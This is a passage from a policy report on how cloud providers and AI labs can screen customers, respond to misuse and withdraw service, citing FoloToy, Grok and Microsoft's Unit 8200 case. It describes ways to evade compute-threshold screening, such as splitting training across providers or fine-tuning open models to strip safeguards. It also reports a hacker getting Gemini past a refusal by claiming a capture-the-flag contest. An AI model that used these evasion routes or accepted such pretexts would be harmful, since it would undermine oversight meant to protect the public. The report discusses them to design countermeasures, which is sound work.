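| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | How much computing took place, and of what kind | Change the pattern, probably losing speed |
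| Code, data and the model itself | Normally no | What the customer is making | Nothing to fake, since nobody looks |

Inferring the type of job from these signs is called workload classification. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular bursts of data traffic between the chips and little contact with the internet. A model answering the public's questions has to exchange data with the outside world constantly.

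In published experiments, software trained on such signs told ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. It may be less accurate in practice, because the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware, and nobody was trying to fool them. Even a 5% error rate could be too high. Suppose a provider hosts 1,000 large jobs, ten of which are frontier training runs, and its software misclassifies 5% of them. It would probably catch nine or ten of the training runs, but it would also flag about 50 other jobs, so roughly five in six flags would be mistaken. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that customers declare what they are doing, and that the provider use the software to decide whom to question further.

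The signs that a customer is training a model will also change as training methods do. In much recent training, a model writes large numbers of answers and learns from their scores, which may look more like serving a model to the public than older training did.

Even all of this information would not show whether a biology model was learning to design vaccines or toxins, or whether its developer had tested it for safety. Customers might one day be able to prove such things without revealing the rest of their work, using chips that run programs in a sealed area and issue a certificate of what ran there. When Heim and colleagues wrote, nobody had fully tested this for auditing AI in commercial use. The chips can also prevent the provider from seeing inside the sealed area, and some providers already sell them for that reason.

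These limits affect what a cloud provider should have known, and therefore its responsibilities under the UN Guiding Principles. A provider that bills a customer for 20,000 chips cannot plausibly claim it didn't know the customer was running something large. It has a better excuse for not knowing what a customer with eight chips was doing, at least until someone complains.

### How much computing is 10^26 operations?

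A screening rule based on computing power needs a threshold. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs that used more than 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single calculation such as multiplying two numbers.

Suppose that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, after allowing for the time it spends waiting for data. Then the threshold works out at

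10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

That takes about 3,470 hours, or 145 days, with 20,000 chips. It would cost almost $140 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. A provider that receives an order of that size has plenty of time to ask questions before switching on the machines.

The answer depends on how fast the chips work in practice. Heim and colleagues estimate that a customer would need about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, or nearly 130 million chip-hours, which implies about half the speed assumed above. A provider that only counts hours could therefore be wrong by a factor of two. Measuring how busy the chips were gives a better estimate. But the simple count is enough to rule out most customers, because it limits how much computing they could have done.

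A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. Egan and Heim wrote that the computing power used to train leading models was doubling every six to twelve months. If that continued for three years, it would grow between eight and 64 times, and a threshold that covered almost nobody at the start would cover many companies by the end. The government could raise the threshold to keep that number small, but developers also learn to get the same ability from less computing, so a higher threshold could let through models more capable than the ones it was originally meant to catch. Egan and Heim suggest reviewing the threshold regularly, and considering how well society can cope with the risks as well as how much computing developers use. That seems right, though regulators would face a difficult judgement at each review.

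### How to stay under the threshold

The simplest way to avoid the threshold is to split the job among providers. If the developer in the example rents a third of its computing power from each of three providers, each provider sees about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, too few to trigger even the 50% warning.

Running all three parts at once is awkward because chips training the same model have to exchange data constantly and work best in one building. But the developer can run them in turn. It trains on 20,000 chips at the first provider for 48 days, saves the unfinished model, copies it to the second provider and continues training there. For this reason, Heim and colleagues propose that providers track the rate of computing as well as the total. The first provider can see that its customer is performing 8 × 10^18 operations a second, fast enough to cross the threshold in five months, and can ask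 why the customer is leaving after seven weeks.

Splitting a job into smaller parts that run simultaneously on different providers also hides the rate of computing use, so the providers have to compare customers to detect it. Egan and Heim suggest a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which lets two companies identify the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists. They also want the government to publish guidance on how competitors can legally share such information. These measures fail if the developer rents through several seemingly unrelated companies, unless the providers know who really owns them.

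Modifying an existing model is much easier to hide. Suppose somebody downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it (trains it further) to remove its safeguards or teach it something dangerous. If this takes 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the threshold, 1,000 of the same chips can finish in under three days, and no provider would get a warning. The original developer may have used far more than 10^26 operations, but on a different account, perhaps years earlier and in another country.

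Egan and Heim's threshold is meant to find the next frontier lab, so it would also miss most of the misuse described so far in this report. The dating-app studio trained no frontier model, and an app that makes fake nudes could run on a modest number of chips. Egan and Heim accept that their scheme would miss smaller specialised models, including some that could help with chemical weapons, and they deliberately left out the computing used to run models after training.

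Cloud providers need signs of risk other than how much computing power a customer rents. The OECD suggests setting criteria for high-risk sales and investigating the sales that meet them before approval, so that ordinary sales aren't delayed. A provider could consider who the customer is, what it says its product does, and whether anyone has complained about it. These criteria are less precise than a numerical threshold, but they also cover customers who rent little computing power.

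### What the US government has tried

American policy on screening cloud customers began as a response to hacking. In 2020, investigators found that attackers linked to Russia had broken into US government networks, partly through Microsoft's cloud services. In January 2021, near the end of his first term, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers. The effort stalled under President Biden after the industry objected, according to Allison and Triolo.

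Biden's 2023 order revived the plan to screen foreign cloud customers and extended it to AI. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring cloud companies and their foreign resellers to identify every foreign customer and its beneficial owners, collecting details such as addresses, payment information and IP addresses. They would also have to report foreigners who trained very large models, including how much computing the training would use, when it would start and finish, and whether the customer had suffered security breaches. The government could then order a provider to close an account or refuse to open one.

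Allison and Triolo noted that a cloud provider knows how many chips a customer is using, but would probably have to rely on the customer's own reports of its safety tests and security breaches.

The department hoped to finish the rule by the end of 2024, and Allison and Triolo thought complaints from industry and allies were unlikely to stop it. But the department had not issued a final rule when Biden left office in January 2025, and Trump revoked Biden's order on AI that month, which removed the basis for reporting large training runs. Trump's 2021 order could still have provided a basis for the identity checks. Microsoft asked for a mandate in December 2026, which suggests no general duty of this kind is in force.

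Export controls stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could still rent them in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, the government has required a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Data centre operators presumably need to find out who their customers are to know whether they need a licence, so the rule should lead to some screening even though that isn't its purpose.

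On 8 December, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked Congress for a much broader law. *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait* (KBY Technologies, 2026) reports that he wants it passed in the first half of 2027, and that it would let the government delay or stop the release of a model it considers too dangerous. The plan includes screening by cloud providers, but reports differ on its scope. *AI Safety Laws Must Pass by 2027, Microsoft Urges* (Mills, 2026) describes a duty on providers that sell computing power on the scale frontier models need. *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves* (Giella, 2026) describes a duty to know the customers who are "accessing AI models", which could cover far more people.

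The difference matters most for open-weight models, which Mills says the plan would exempt along with smaller ones. Smith argued that screening cloud customers would partly protect against the misuse of open-weight models, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers amid rising security fears* (2026). This makes sense if providers have to screen customers who run or modify such models. If they screen only customers who rent enough chips to train a new model, someone who fine-tunes a downloaded one in three days would not be screened.

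### Three aims that need different rules

Allison and Triolo observe that the 2024 proposal tried to solve three problems at once: hackers who rent American servers, Chinese companies that get around chip controls, and dangerous new AI models. The three call for different checks:

| Aim | Whom to check | Would a threshold help? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop hackers renting servers | Foreign customers of any size | No, since hacking may need little computing |
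| Keep advanced chips from Chinese companies | Those companies and their subsidiaries, wherever they rent | Partly |
| Reduce the danger from new frontier models | Every large developer, American or foreign | Yes, if it trains the model from the beginning |

The threshold helps only partly with the second aim because small jobs matter too. Heim and Egan (2023) pointed out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that a Chinese company could run many small tasks on American clouds, freeing its chips at home for a large one. They suggested that the government collect figures every six months on how much computing power each region rents.

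The proposed rule covered only foreign customers, which made little sense for safety because Americans can train equally dangerous models. Biden's order required American developers to report their own large training runs, but nobody had a clear way to check the reports. Heim and colleagues wanted providers to screen domestic customers too, partly to help verify these reports.

Mixing the aims also confuses what counts as leverage, which the UN defines as the ability to change wrongful conduct. A provider that withholds chips until a developer secures and properly tests its model is using leverage, because the developer can get the chips by doing better. A rule that refuses Chinese companies because they are Chinese may be justified on military grounds, but a Chinese lab can't earn access by being careful, so the rule gives it no reason to be. Congolese miners faced the same problem when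 buyers avoided the whole region.

Heim and Egan opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers for a related reason. A customer who has already gone to a Chinese provider can't be threatened with losing an American one. A cloud provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any time, whereas the United States can't take back an exported chip or see what its owner does with it. They wanted to refuse specific organisations that the US government had already restricted, keep monitoring the others, and tighten the rules quickly if a serious danger appeared.

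### Privacy, cost and rivals abroad

Foreign customers might reasonably fear that a form listing their owners, training plans and security failures would end up with American intelligence agencies. In 2022, the US government used a surveillance law to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts, as Heim and colleagues note. A group of French experts warned President Macron that the 2024 proposal threatened trade secrets and could strengthen American dominance. These objections could be valid even if they partly reflect the influence of Mistral, a French AI company, as Allison and Triolo suspect.

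Supporters reply that frontier-scale screening affects only a few companies, which have weaker privacy claims than individuals do, and uses figures the provider already has. This is a good defence of Egan and Heim's scheme, but a poor one of the 2024 proposal to identify every foreign customer, however small. Providers could also keep most records themselves and report only when they suspect a violation. For customers in allied countries, Heim and colleagues suggest reporting to the customer's own government, which would share some of the information with the US government. That would probably make the scheme slower, but more governments might accept it.

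Cost is a weaker objection as long as the threshold stays high. US financial companies spent an estimated $40.7 billion preventing financial crime in 2022, but they have to check millions of ordinary people. Egan and Heim expect most cloud customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it, and a customer spending over $100 million on chips can afford the paperwork. The cost would rise quickly if the law covered everyone who uses an AI model. Small cloud providers would be hit hardest because they have fewer customers over whom to spread the cost of a compliance department.

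Foreign rivals are a more serious threat. A developer who dislikes American rules can rent from a provider in a country without them, and the most dangerous customers have the strongest reason to do so. Heim and colleagues suggest that the United States and its allies, which control the supply of the best chips, could sell them only to countries that screen cloud customers. This might work while their chips remain clearly better. But as Heim and colleagues acknowledge, it would also cost American chip companies sales and encourage other countries to develop alternatives.

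### Whether Microsoft is asking for its own benefit

Microsoft would probably find screening easier than its smaller competitors would. In *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, Endicott (2026) says the company's proposals look like an attempt to make it harder for others to follow its path. The exemption for open-weight models could also help Microsoft because, as The News International points out, people who use those models need to rent computers from somebody.

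A more specific danger is that the provider may compete with the customers it screens. Microsoft develops its own AI, and a rival lab that has to explain a large order to Microsoft would reveal roughly when its next model is coming and how big it will be. The provider already learns some of this from the order, but a law shouldn't make the provider collect more unless the law also requires it to keep the information from the staff who develop and sell its own models. The customer could report the most sensitive details directly to the government and give the provider only a receipt.

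The rule could be good policy even though Microsoft has an interest in it. Egan and Heim, who have no cloud business to protect, reached a similar conclusion, although they cited Microsoft's earlier support as a sign that industry would cooperate. A provider that asks difficult questions alone will lose some customers to competitors that don't, so it is reasonable to want every provider to ask them. Congress can limit the advantage to large companies by basing the duty on the size of the customer's order, so that a small provider with no frontier-scale customers has almost nothing to do.

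Cloud providers can already screen their largest customers without waiting for Congress. Before renting out 20,000 chips, for example, a provider can require the customer to disclose who owns it and how it will protect and test its model. The customer would probably answer, because it would find it hard to get that many chips elsewhere at short notice.

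## Responding when a deployer misuses a model or deploys it unsafely

Labs usually ask new customers far less than Microsoft wants cloud providers to ask. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, applied for developer access to five companies' models. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the group planned to build and whether it was for children, according to Landymore, in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* (2026). The group then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking under 15 minutes each time.

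A lab that accepts almost any customer has to do most of its enforcement after something goes wrong. The customer may be a criminal or an ordinary company with an unsafe product, and at first the lab often can't tell which.

### An order of steps

The OECD recommends that companies develop systems for monitoring and responding to incidents, but it leaves the details to them. A lab could reasonably proceed in this order:

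1. Receive a signal, and record when it arrived.
2. Verify it, by reading the relevant requests if the lab keeps them or by trying the product as a user would.
3. Judge how severe the harm is and whether it is likely to continue.
4. Contact the deployer with the evidence and ask for an explanation.
5. Require a specific fix by a specific date, and explain how the lab will test it.
6. Restrict the feature that does the harm if the deployer misses the date.
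7. Suspend the deployer's access if the restriction isn't enough.
8. Decide whether to restore access, and on what conditions.

The lab should record the date because doing nothing after a credible warning can turn it from a linked company into a contributor.

The early steps do little harm to an innocent customer, and the lab can easily undo them. They also leave the deployer a reason to improve.

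### Where the signals come from

Labs publish reports about misuse they have caught, and most of the cases involve people who set out to deceive. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covers two propaganda campaigns. In one, Russian operatives ran a fake research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. The other used fake Iranian journalists. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that OpenAI banned accounts linked to both.

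In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of accounts, probably from China, one of which generated comments blaming AI data centres for families' rising electricity bills. In August, OpenAI banned accounts behind romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police scams in the Cambodian town of Poipet. It also blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

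Blocking new registrations makes sense because banned groups come back. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that returned and used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that abusers may use different models at different stages of their work. A lab that finds such a group should tell the other companies involved, because its own ban may stop only part of the operation.

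In November 2025, Google's threat intelligence group reported that Gemini had refused to help a hacker linked to China. The hacker then claimed to be competing in a "capture the flag" contest, a legal game in which people practise breaking into computers, and Gemini gave useful answers. Google disabled the hacker's accounts and used the case to improve its safeguards. Real students truthfully give the same explanation, so a lab can't treat it as proof of innocence or guilt.

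These reports are good evidence that labs can find organised deception, but weaker evidence that labs notice when a legitimate company sells something unsafe, since OpenAI learned of the best-known such case from a consumer group. A report about an operation the lab caught also can't show how many others it missed or how many innocent accounts it suspected.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose a lab has one million accounts, of which 100 are abusive. Its detection software catches 95% of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags only 0.5% of the others. That gives

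0.95 × 100 = 95 abusive accounts flagged

0.005 × 999,900 ≈ 5,000 innocent accounts flagged

Of roughly 5,100 flagged accounts, fewer than 2% are abusive. If the lab closed them all, it would shut out about 53 innocent customers for every abusive one, and it would still miss five abusers. As with the software for spotting frontier training runs, most flags are mistaken because the target is rare.

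A second check helps a lot if it relies on different evidence. Suppose it confirms 90% of the abusive accounts and wrongly confirms 2% of the innocent ones. About 86 abusive and 100 innocent accounts remain, so a little under half of the accounts flagged by both checks are abusive. That justifies asking the customer questions, but not termination.

People can do much of the remaining work. Reviewing all of the original flags at ten minutes each would take about 850 hours, or five months of one person's time, and a frontier lab can afford to pay for that.

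The same software's flags are more often correct in a riskier group. Among 10,000 new accounts that share payment cards or show other signs of belonging to a reseller, perhaps 100 are abusive. The software would flag 95 of those and about 50 innocent accounts, so about two-thirds of its flags would be correct.

Some signals are much stronger than this from the start. Labs can compare uploaded files with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images, a method called hash matching. A match is far less likely to be a mistake than a guess about what a conversation means. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American centre for missing and exploited children, in the first half of 2026, of which 12,614 came from hash matching. A complaint about a product on public sale can also be strong evidence, because the lab can buy the product and repeat the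 conversation.

### When to act before asking

The OECD judges severity by how grave the harm is, how many people it affects, and whether it can be undone. It then considers how likely the harm is. An airline's chatbot that misquotes the refund rules may affect thousands of passengers, but the airline can refund them. The OECD gives a chatbot that recommends self-harm as an example of harm that can't be undone.

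It also suggests setting "risk-tolerance" thresholds to sort harms into low, medium and high. BSR objects to the idea of risk tolerance because a company isn't entitled to accept a risk to other people's rights. The two positions can be reconciled if a lab responds to every harm and uses the thresholds only to decide how quickly.

How bad must a harm be before the lab suspends a customer first and investigates afterwards? Let p be the chance that the signal is right, H the harm that suspension would prevent while the lab checks, and C the harm that suspension would do to an innocent customer and its users. Suspending at once does more good than harm when

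p × H > (1 − p) × C

With the first flag in the example, H has to be about 53 times C. A flag that suggests someone is assembling a biological weapon easily meets this test, while one that suggests marketing spam doesn't. After the second check, H only has to be about 1.2 times C.

Nobody can measure H and C precisely, but a lab can lower C by choosing a narrower response, which makes fast action easier to justify. Refusing a single request barely disrupts an innocent customer, so a lab can do it on weak evidence. Turning off image uploads for a day is more disruptive, and closing every account in a company is more disruptive still.

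The lab also has a good reason to skip the warning when it would mainly help the customer destroy evidence or move to new accounts. The lab should still verify the signal, even if an emergency forces it to suspend the customer first. In that case, it should finish checking within hours or days and lift the suspension if the signal was wrong.

### Careless deployers and malicious ones

Whether a warning is useful depends largely on what kind of customer receives it:

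| | Careless deployer | Malicious customer |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A real company that answers its post | False, or constantly changing |
| The harm | A defect in a product that would sell without it | The purpose of the product |
| Reaction to a complaint | Explains, and lets the lab test a fix | Hides, lies or disappears |
| Best first response | Evidence, a deadline and perhaps technical help | Suspension, and a search for linked accounts |

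The dating-app studio fits the malicious column well, and a fixed deadline would only have given it more time to collect money.

In other cases, someone other than the deployer is responsible for the misuse. If a thief is using an honest company's stolen password, the company needs a new password and should not be punished. If a few of an honest deployer's users abuse the product, the lab should give the deployer enough detail to remove them, and suspend the deployer only if it refuses or can't do so.

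A malicious operation may employ people who have done nothing wrong. The Russian research centre hired Latin Americans who, as far as OpenAI could tell, did honest research without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI was still free to stop serving the operation, but the workers' apparent innocence is a reason to be careful about naming individuals or banning them from everything else.

A careless deployer can also lose the benefit of the doubt. Good intentions don't reduce the harm to the person affected, and a company that ignores two warnings about the same defect has chosen not to fix it. After that, the lab should trust the company's promises about as little as a fraudster's.

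### The teddy bear that talked about sex

FoloToy, a toymaker in Singapore, sold a teddy bear called Kumma for $99. The bear used OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to CP24's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025). The consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund tested it for *Trouble in Toyland*, its annual report on dangerous toys, published in November 2025. The bear gave detailed instructions for lighting a match and discussed sexual topics in conversations lasting more than ten minutes, according to The National (2025). It also asked the tester about their own sexual preferences, according to AFP.

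OpenAI suspended FoloToy the next day but did not disclose the terms, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (2025). A spokesperson told NPR that FoloToy had violated OpenAI's policies (Michigan Public, 2025). Futurism reported that FoloToy first promised to withdraw only Kumma, but then withdrew all its products for a safety audit.

Skipping the deadline was reasonable in this case because the users were children, a parent couldn't make a child forget a conversation, and anyone could check the evidence by buying one of the toy bears. FoloToy looks more careless than malicious, but the harm was serious enough that intent mattered less.

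It is less clear whether the suspension lasted. Before the end of November, FoloToy announced that it had spent a "full week" on the audit and was selling the toys again. Customers could choose which model ran their bear, and the options now included OpenAI's new GPT-5.1. Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, inferred that the suspension was over, but neither company would confirm it. AFP reported that FoloToy's website credited another supplier, the Coze platform of the Chinese company ByteDance.

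In March 2026, OpenAI told the consumer group that FoloToy's access was still revoked, but FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1. Landymore suggests that FoloToy might have lied, opened an account under another name, or run one of OpenAI's open-weight models. OpenAI could have investigated further by buying a bear, talking to it, and searching its own traffic for that conversation, if it had the records. OpenAI did not publicly explain the discrepancy.

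There are no known terms for restoring FoloToy's access, and OpenAI says it never restored it. Whichever explanation is right, OpenAI missed an opportunity. If it had published what a toymaker must do to regain access, FoloToy would have known what to change, and other toymakers could have made the same changes before anyone complained.

When the group retested Kumma in December, the bear no longer taught children to light matches or discussed fetishes. It is hard to know how much of this improvement was due to OpenAI. FoloToy was also facing terrible publicity just before Christmas, and much of its overhaul seems to have been a switch from GPT-4o to a newer model. Some of the worst answers, including those about matches and knives, came when the bear was running a model from the French company Mistral, which OpenAI's suspension couldn't affect.

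A week may also be too short to find out whether such a toy is safe. Suppose Kumma still misbehaved in one of every 100 long conversations. An auditor who held 20 long conversations would have an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong. To be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1%, the auditor would need about 300 long conversations without a failure. Short conversations wouldn't be enough, because the original problems appeared in long ones. A lab that requires a fix should specify a test like this and preferably have someone other than the deployer run it.

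OpenAI had said that toymakers were responsible for keeping children safe from unsuitable content. They are, but the OECD holds that no company should shift its own responsibility to others. Google's written rules are stricter and forbid developers to use its models in products for minors, yet the consumer group found at least five toys marketed as using Gemini. A lab could find such products with an ordinary web search. After Kumma, any large lab would find it difficult to argue that it couldn't have known about the risk.

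### Grok and the companies that distributed it

The procedure assumes that the lab wants the deployer to stop, so it works badly when the two are the same company. In January 2026, xAI both made Grok and owned X, where users were publicly asking Grok to undress women in photographs. Grok often did so, and some of the images were of children.

On 9 January, X limited Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers. Fewer people could then make sexualised images, and those who did were easier to identify, but X was now selling the ability to make them. About five days later, X said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Reuters reporters who tested Grok in the following weeks still got sexualised images in some cases, so restrictions need testing just as other fixes do.

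After xAI had been slow to use its control over its own product, three American senators, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps from their stores until the problem was solved. Both apps stayed available. Apple or Google may have applied pressure in private, and that could well have been the right first step, but the women in the photographs could not tell whether either company had done so.

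Removing X would have been drastic because many people use it for news and conversation unrelated to Grok, though they and the abusers could still have reached it through a browser. The app stores had milder options. They could have given xAI a deadline to disable the editing of real people's photographs, refused updates to the apps until it did, and, if that failed, removed the separate Grok app while leaving X alone. The stores were at least linked to the harm, and the longer they distributed the apps without using their leverage, the closer they came to contributing to it.

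Outside hosts had less leverage. Grok ran largely on xAI's own computers, so no ordinary cloud provider could switch off the image generator.

Payment companies were better placed, especially after 9 January, when using the feature on X began to require a subscription. In July 2025, the game stores Steam and Itch.io had removed or hidden many adult games, citing pressure from payment companies or their rules. No major card network announced a comparable step against X. A network could have required X to disable the feature as a condition of processing subscriptions, without affecting its advertising or other business. The removal of lawful games is one good reason to dislike card networks deciding what people may see, but the case for intervening is much stronger for sexual images of real people who haven't consented, and especially of children, than for fictional games.

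X changed its policy within weeks, but regulators were investigating and Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, so it is unclear whether anything the distributors did made a difference.

### Mistakes and appeals

Some suspensions will be wrong however careful the lab is. Anthropic publishes figures that give a partial idea of how many:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
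|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The first row comes from Anthropic (2025). In the second row, the number of bans comes from Anthropic, and the rest comes secondhand from a blog post, *Anthropic Bans Can Hit Teams, APIs and Billing Separately*. The table leaves out the first half of 2025, for which Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 bans and 35,000 appeals.

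Bans rose nearly eightfold between the last two periods, and the share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled. Anthropic may have been making more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them. The kinds of accounts it banned may also have changed. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* explains that the company also bans accounts opened from unsupported countries and accounts that break its terms of service, so most of the 11.4 million banned accounts may not have harmed anyone.

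The figures also don't show how many bans were wrong. If every successful appeal corrected a mistake, at least 42,000 bans were wrong in six months. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, the total was about 1.2 million. The true number is probably much closer to 42,000, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, but some innocent people will have given up or never tried.

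Anthropic could narrow this range without revealing its methods. It could have staff who weren't involved in the original decisions recheck 1,000 random bans. If 20 were wrong, that would suggest about 228,000 mistakes among the 11.4 million. It could also publish how many accounts its software flagged, how many a person reviewed, and how long appeals took. Without the number reviewed, outsiders can't tell whether the rise in bans reflects more abuse or more searching for it.

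A wrongful ban does the most damage when it covers a whole organisation. *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, an unverified customer post, describes a company whose administrators could no longer view usage or billing because Anthropic had banned their email addresses. According to the post, the company didn't know why it had been banned, wondered whether conversations about fertiliser had looked suspicious, and got no reply to its messages to Anthropic.

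If the account is accurate, the company could not have avoided repeating its mistake. A lab has a legitimate reason to keep its detection methods secret, since an explanation that helps a farmer correct a mistake may also help a bomb-maker avoid detection. But the lab can usually name the rule, the project and the approximate date without revealing what triggered the detection. If the customer is an established business, the lab can suspend only the flagged project, and it should keep billing and administration separate from access to the model.

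Banned customers also need an appeal process they can use. People must log in with the banned account to reach Anthropic's appeal form, which confirms who is appealing but could prevent an appeal by someone whose login no longer works. Anthropic does let holders of banned individual accounts export their data. A business with thousands of its own users needs an answer within a day or so, from a reviewer who didn't make the original decision.

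Suspending a deployer may hurt its users even when the suspension is justified. If a lab cuts off a clinic's chatbot for giving dangerous advice about medicines, patients can no longer use it to book appointments. BSR advises companies to look for harms that their safety measures create, and the OECD wants companies to phase out AI systems without creating new risks. The lab could block questions about medicines immediately and keep appointment booking working for a few days while the clinic arranges for staff to answer the phone.

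## Withdrawing service from a customer

Disengagement means ending the business relationship, or the part of it connected with harm. A suspended customer can fix the problem and get its service back, but a supplier that disengages gives up most of its influence over what the customer does next. In the best-documented example in cloud computing, Microsoft stopped supplying some services in September 2025 to an Israeli military unit that had reportedly used them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft enforced its rules against a powerful customer, but the unit had apparently already moved its data.

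### The test for disengagement

Under the commentary to Principle 19 of the UN Guiding Principles, a company linked to a harm should consider ending the relationship if the harm continues after it has used its leverage and tried to increase it. The more severe the harm, the less time the company can spend on these efforts. An AI lab might reasonably give an insurer three months to hire people to review rejected claims, but it couldn't give a customer three months to stop making images of child abuse.

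The company can also consider how crucial the relationship is. The UN calls a relationship crucial if it provides something essential to the business that the company can't reasonably get elsewhere. This definition fits a lab that depends on one chip maker much better than it fits a cloud provider with thousands of customers. A seller that says it can't afford to lose a customer's money has a weaker excuse for continuing the service. The UN also expects a company to face harder questions when a relationship is crucial.

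The OECD also calls disengagement a last resort, but accepts it when attempts to reduce the harm have failed, when the company considers such attempts unfeasible, or when the harm is too severe. So a supplier doesn't always have to try persuasion first. But the OECD would often prefer the company to stay if there is a realistic prospect of improvement.

Finally, the company has to consider who would suffer if it left. Leaving may harm the people it wants to protect, as when Telenor's exit from Myanmar gave owners close to the army control of its customers' records. The OECD therefore wants companies to consult those affected and plan the exit.

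Neither list of factors includes whether the customer can buy the same service from another supplier. That option reduces the supplier's leverage, but it doesn't determine whether the supplier should keep providing the service.

### What a company owes if it stays

A company that continues to serve the customer has to keep trying to reduce the harm and be able to show its efforts. Under the UN commentary, it should also be prepared to accept the reputational, financial and legal consequences of the relationship.

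For companies that can't end a customer relationship, the OECD recommends reporting the situation internally, monitoring the relationship, and revisiting the decision when circumstances change. It also suggests that a company may benefit from explaining publicly why it has stayed, what pressure it is applying, and how it will monitor the customer.

A company can easily promise to keep monitoring, but outsiders will find it hard to check whether it does. It could make the promise more credible by setting a date for its next decision and stating what would have to improve by then. Outsiders learn almost nothing from a statement like "we continue to engage," though the company may have to keep some details confidential.

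### What the Israeli military kept on Azure

On 6 August 2025, the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Their joint investigation drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* gives the fullest account.

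The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects, but its commander, Yossi Sariel, wanted to keep the calls of millions. In late 2021 he met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit on a separate, customised area of Azure. Sources described the goal as storing "a million calls an hour".

By July 2025, the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data (equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio) on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, and smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. The documents didn't show how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200.

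Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. One officer said that when the army wanted to arrest someone in the West Bank but lacked a good enough reason, it found an excuse in the recordings. Several sources said the system had saved Israeli lives by detecting planned attacks. That may be true, but it wouldn't justify recording an entire population, most of whom weren't suspected of anything.

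Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, that it had not known about the surveillance of civilians, and that Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes. The Israeli military said its agreements with companies were legally supervised, and later added that Microsoft had not worked with it on storing or processing data. Microsoft's investigation soon found evidence that the defence ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands.

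### One review found nothing, and the next found evidence

Microsoft had received warnings before August. In February 2025, the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military used Azure to compile information from mass surveillance, including phone calls and text messages, which it transcribed and translated. According to the Associated Press' later article, *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025), the February investigation also connected several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200.

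Microsoft responded with an internal review and hired an outside firm to help. In May it said it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents, and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza or that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. It did not name the firm or release the firm's report, according to Fortune.

Microsoft (2025) acknowledged that its review couldn't cover what customers did with its software on their own machines, or what the Israeli government did on clouds run by other companies. But these limits don't explain why the review missed the phone calls, which the unit was reportedly keeping on Microsoft's own servers. The reviewers may have concentrated on whether Azure helped to select targets, and not on what data customers were storing. The staff they interviewed may also have known more than they said.

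On 15 August, nine days after the Guardian's report, Microsoft announced a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consulting firm. On 25 September, Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services. He did not name the unit. Davies and Abraham (2025) described the withdrawal in *Israel/OPT* as the first known case of an American technology company withdrawing services from the Israeli military since the war in Gaza began.

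Microsoft withdrew service 50 days after the Guardian's report and about seven months after the Associated Press's. Fifty days is fairly quick for a large company investigating a government, but the Associated Press had already named the unit and the type of data to look for, and seven months is slow when the harm might include deaths.

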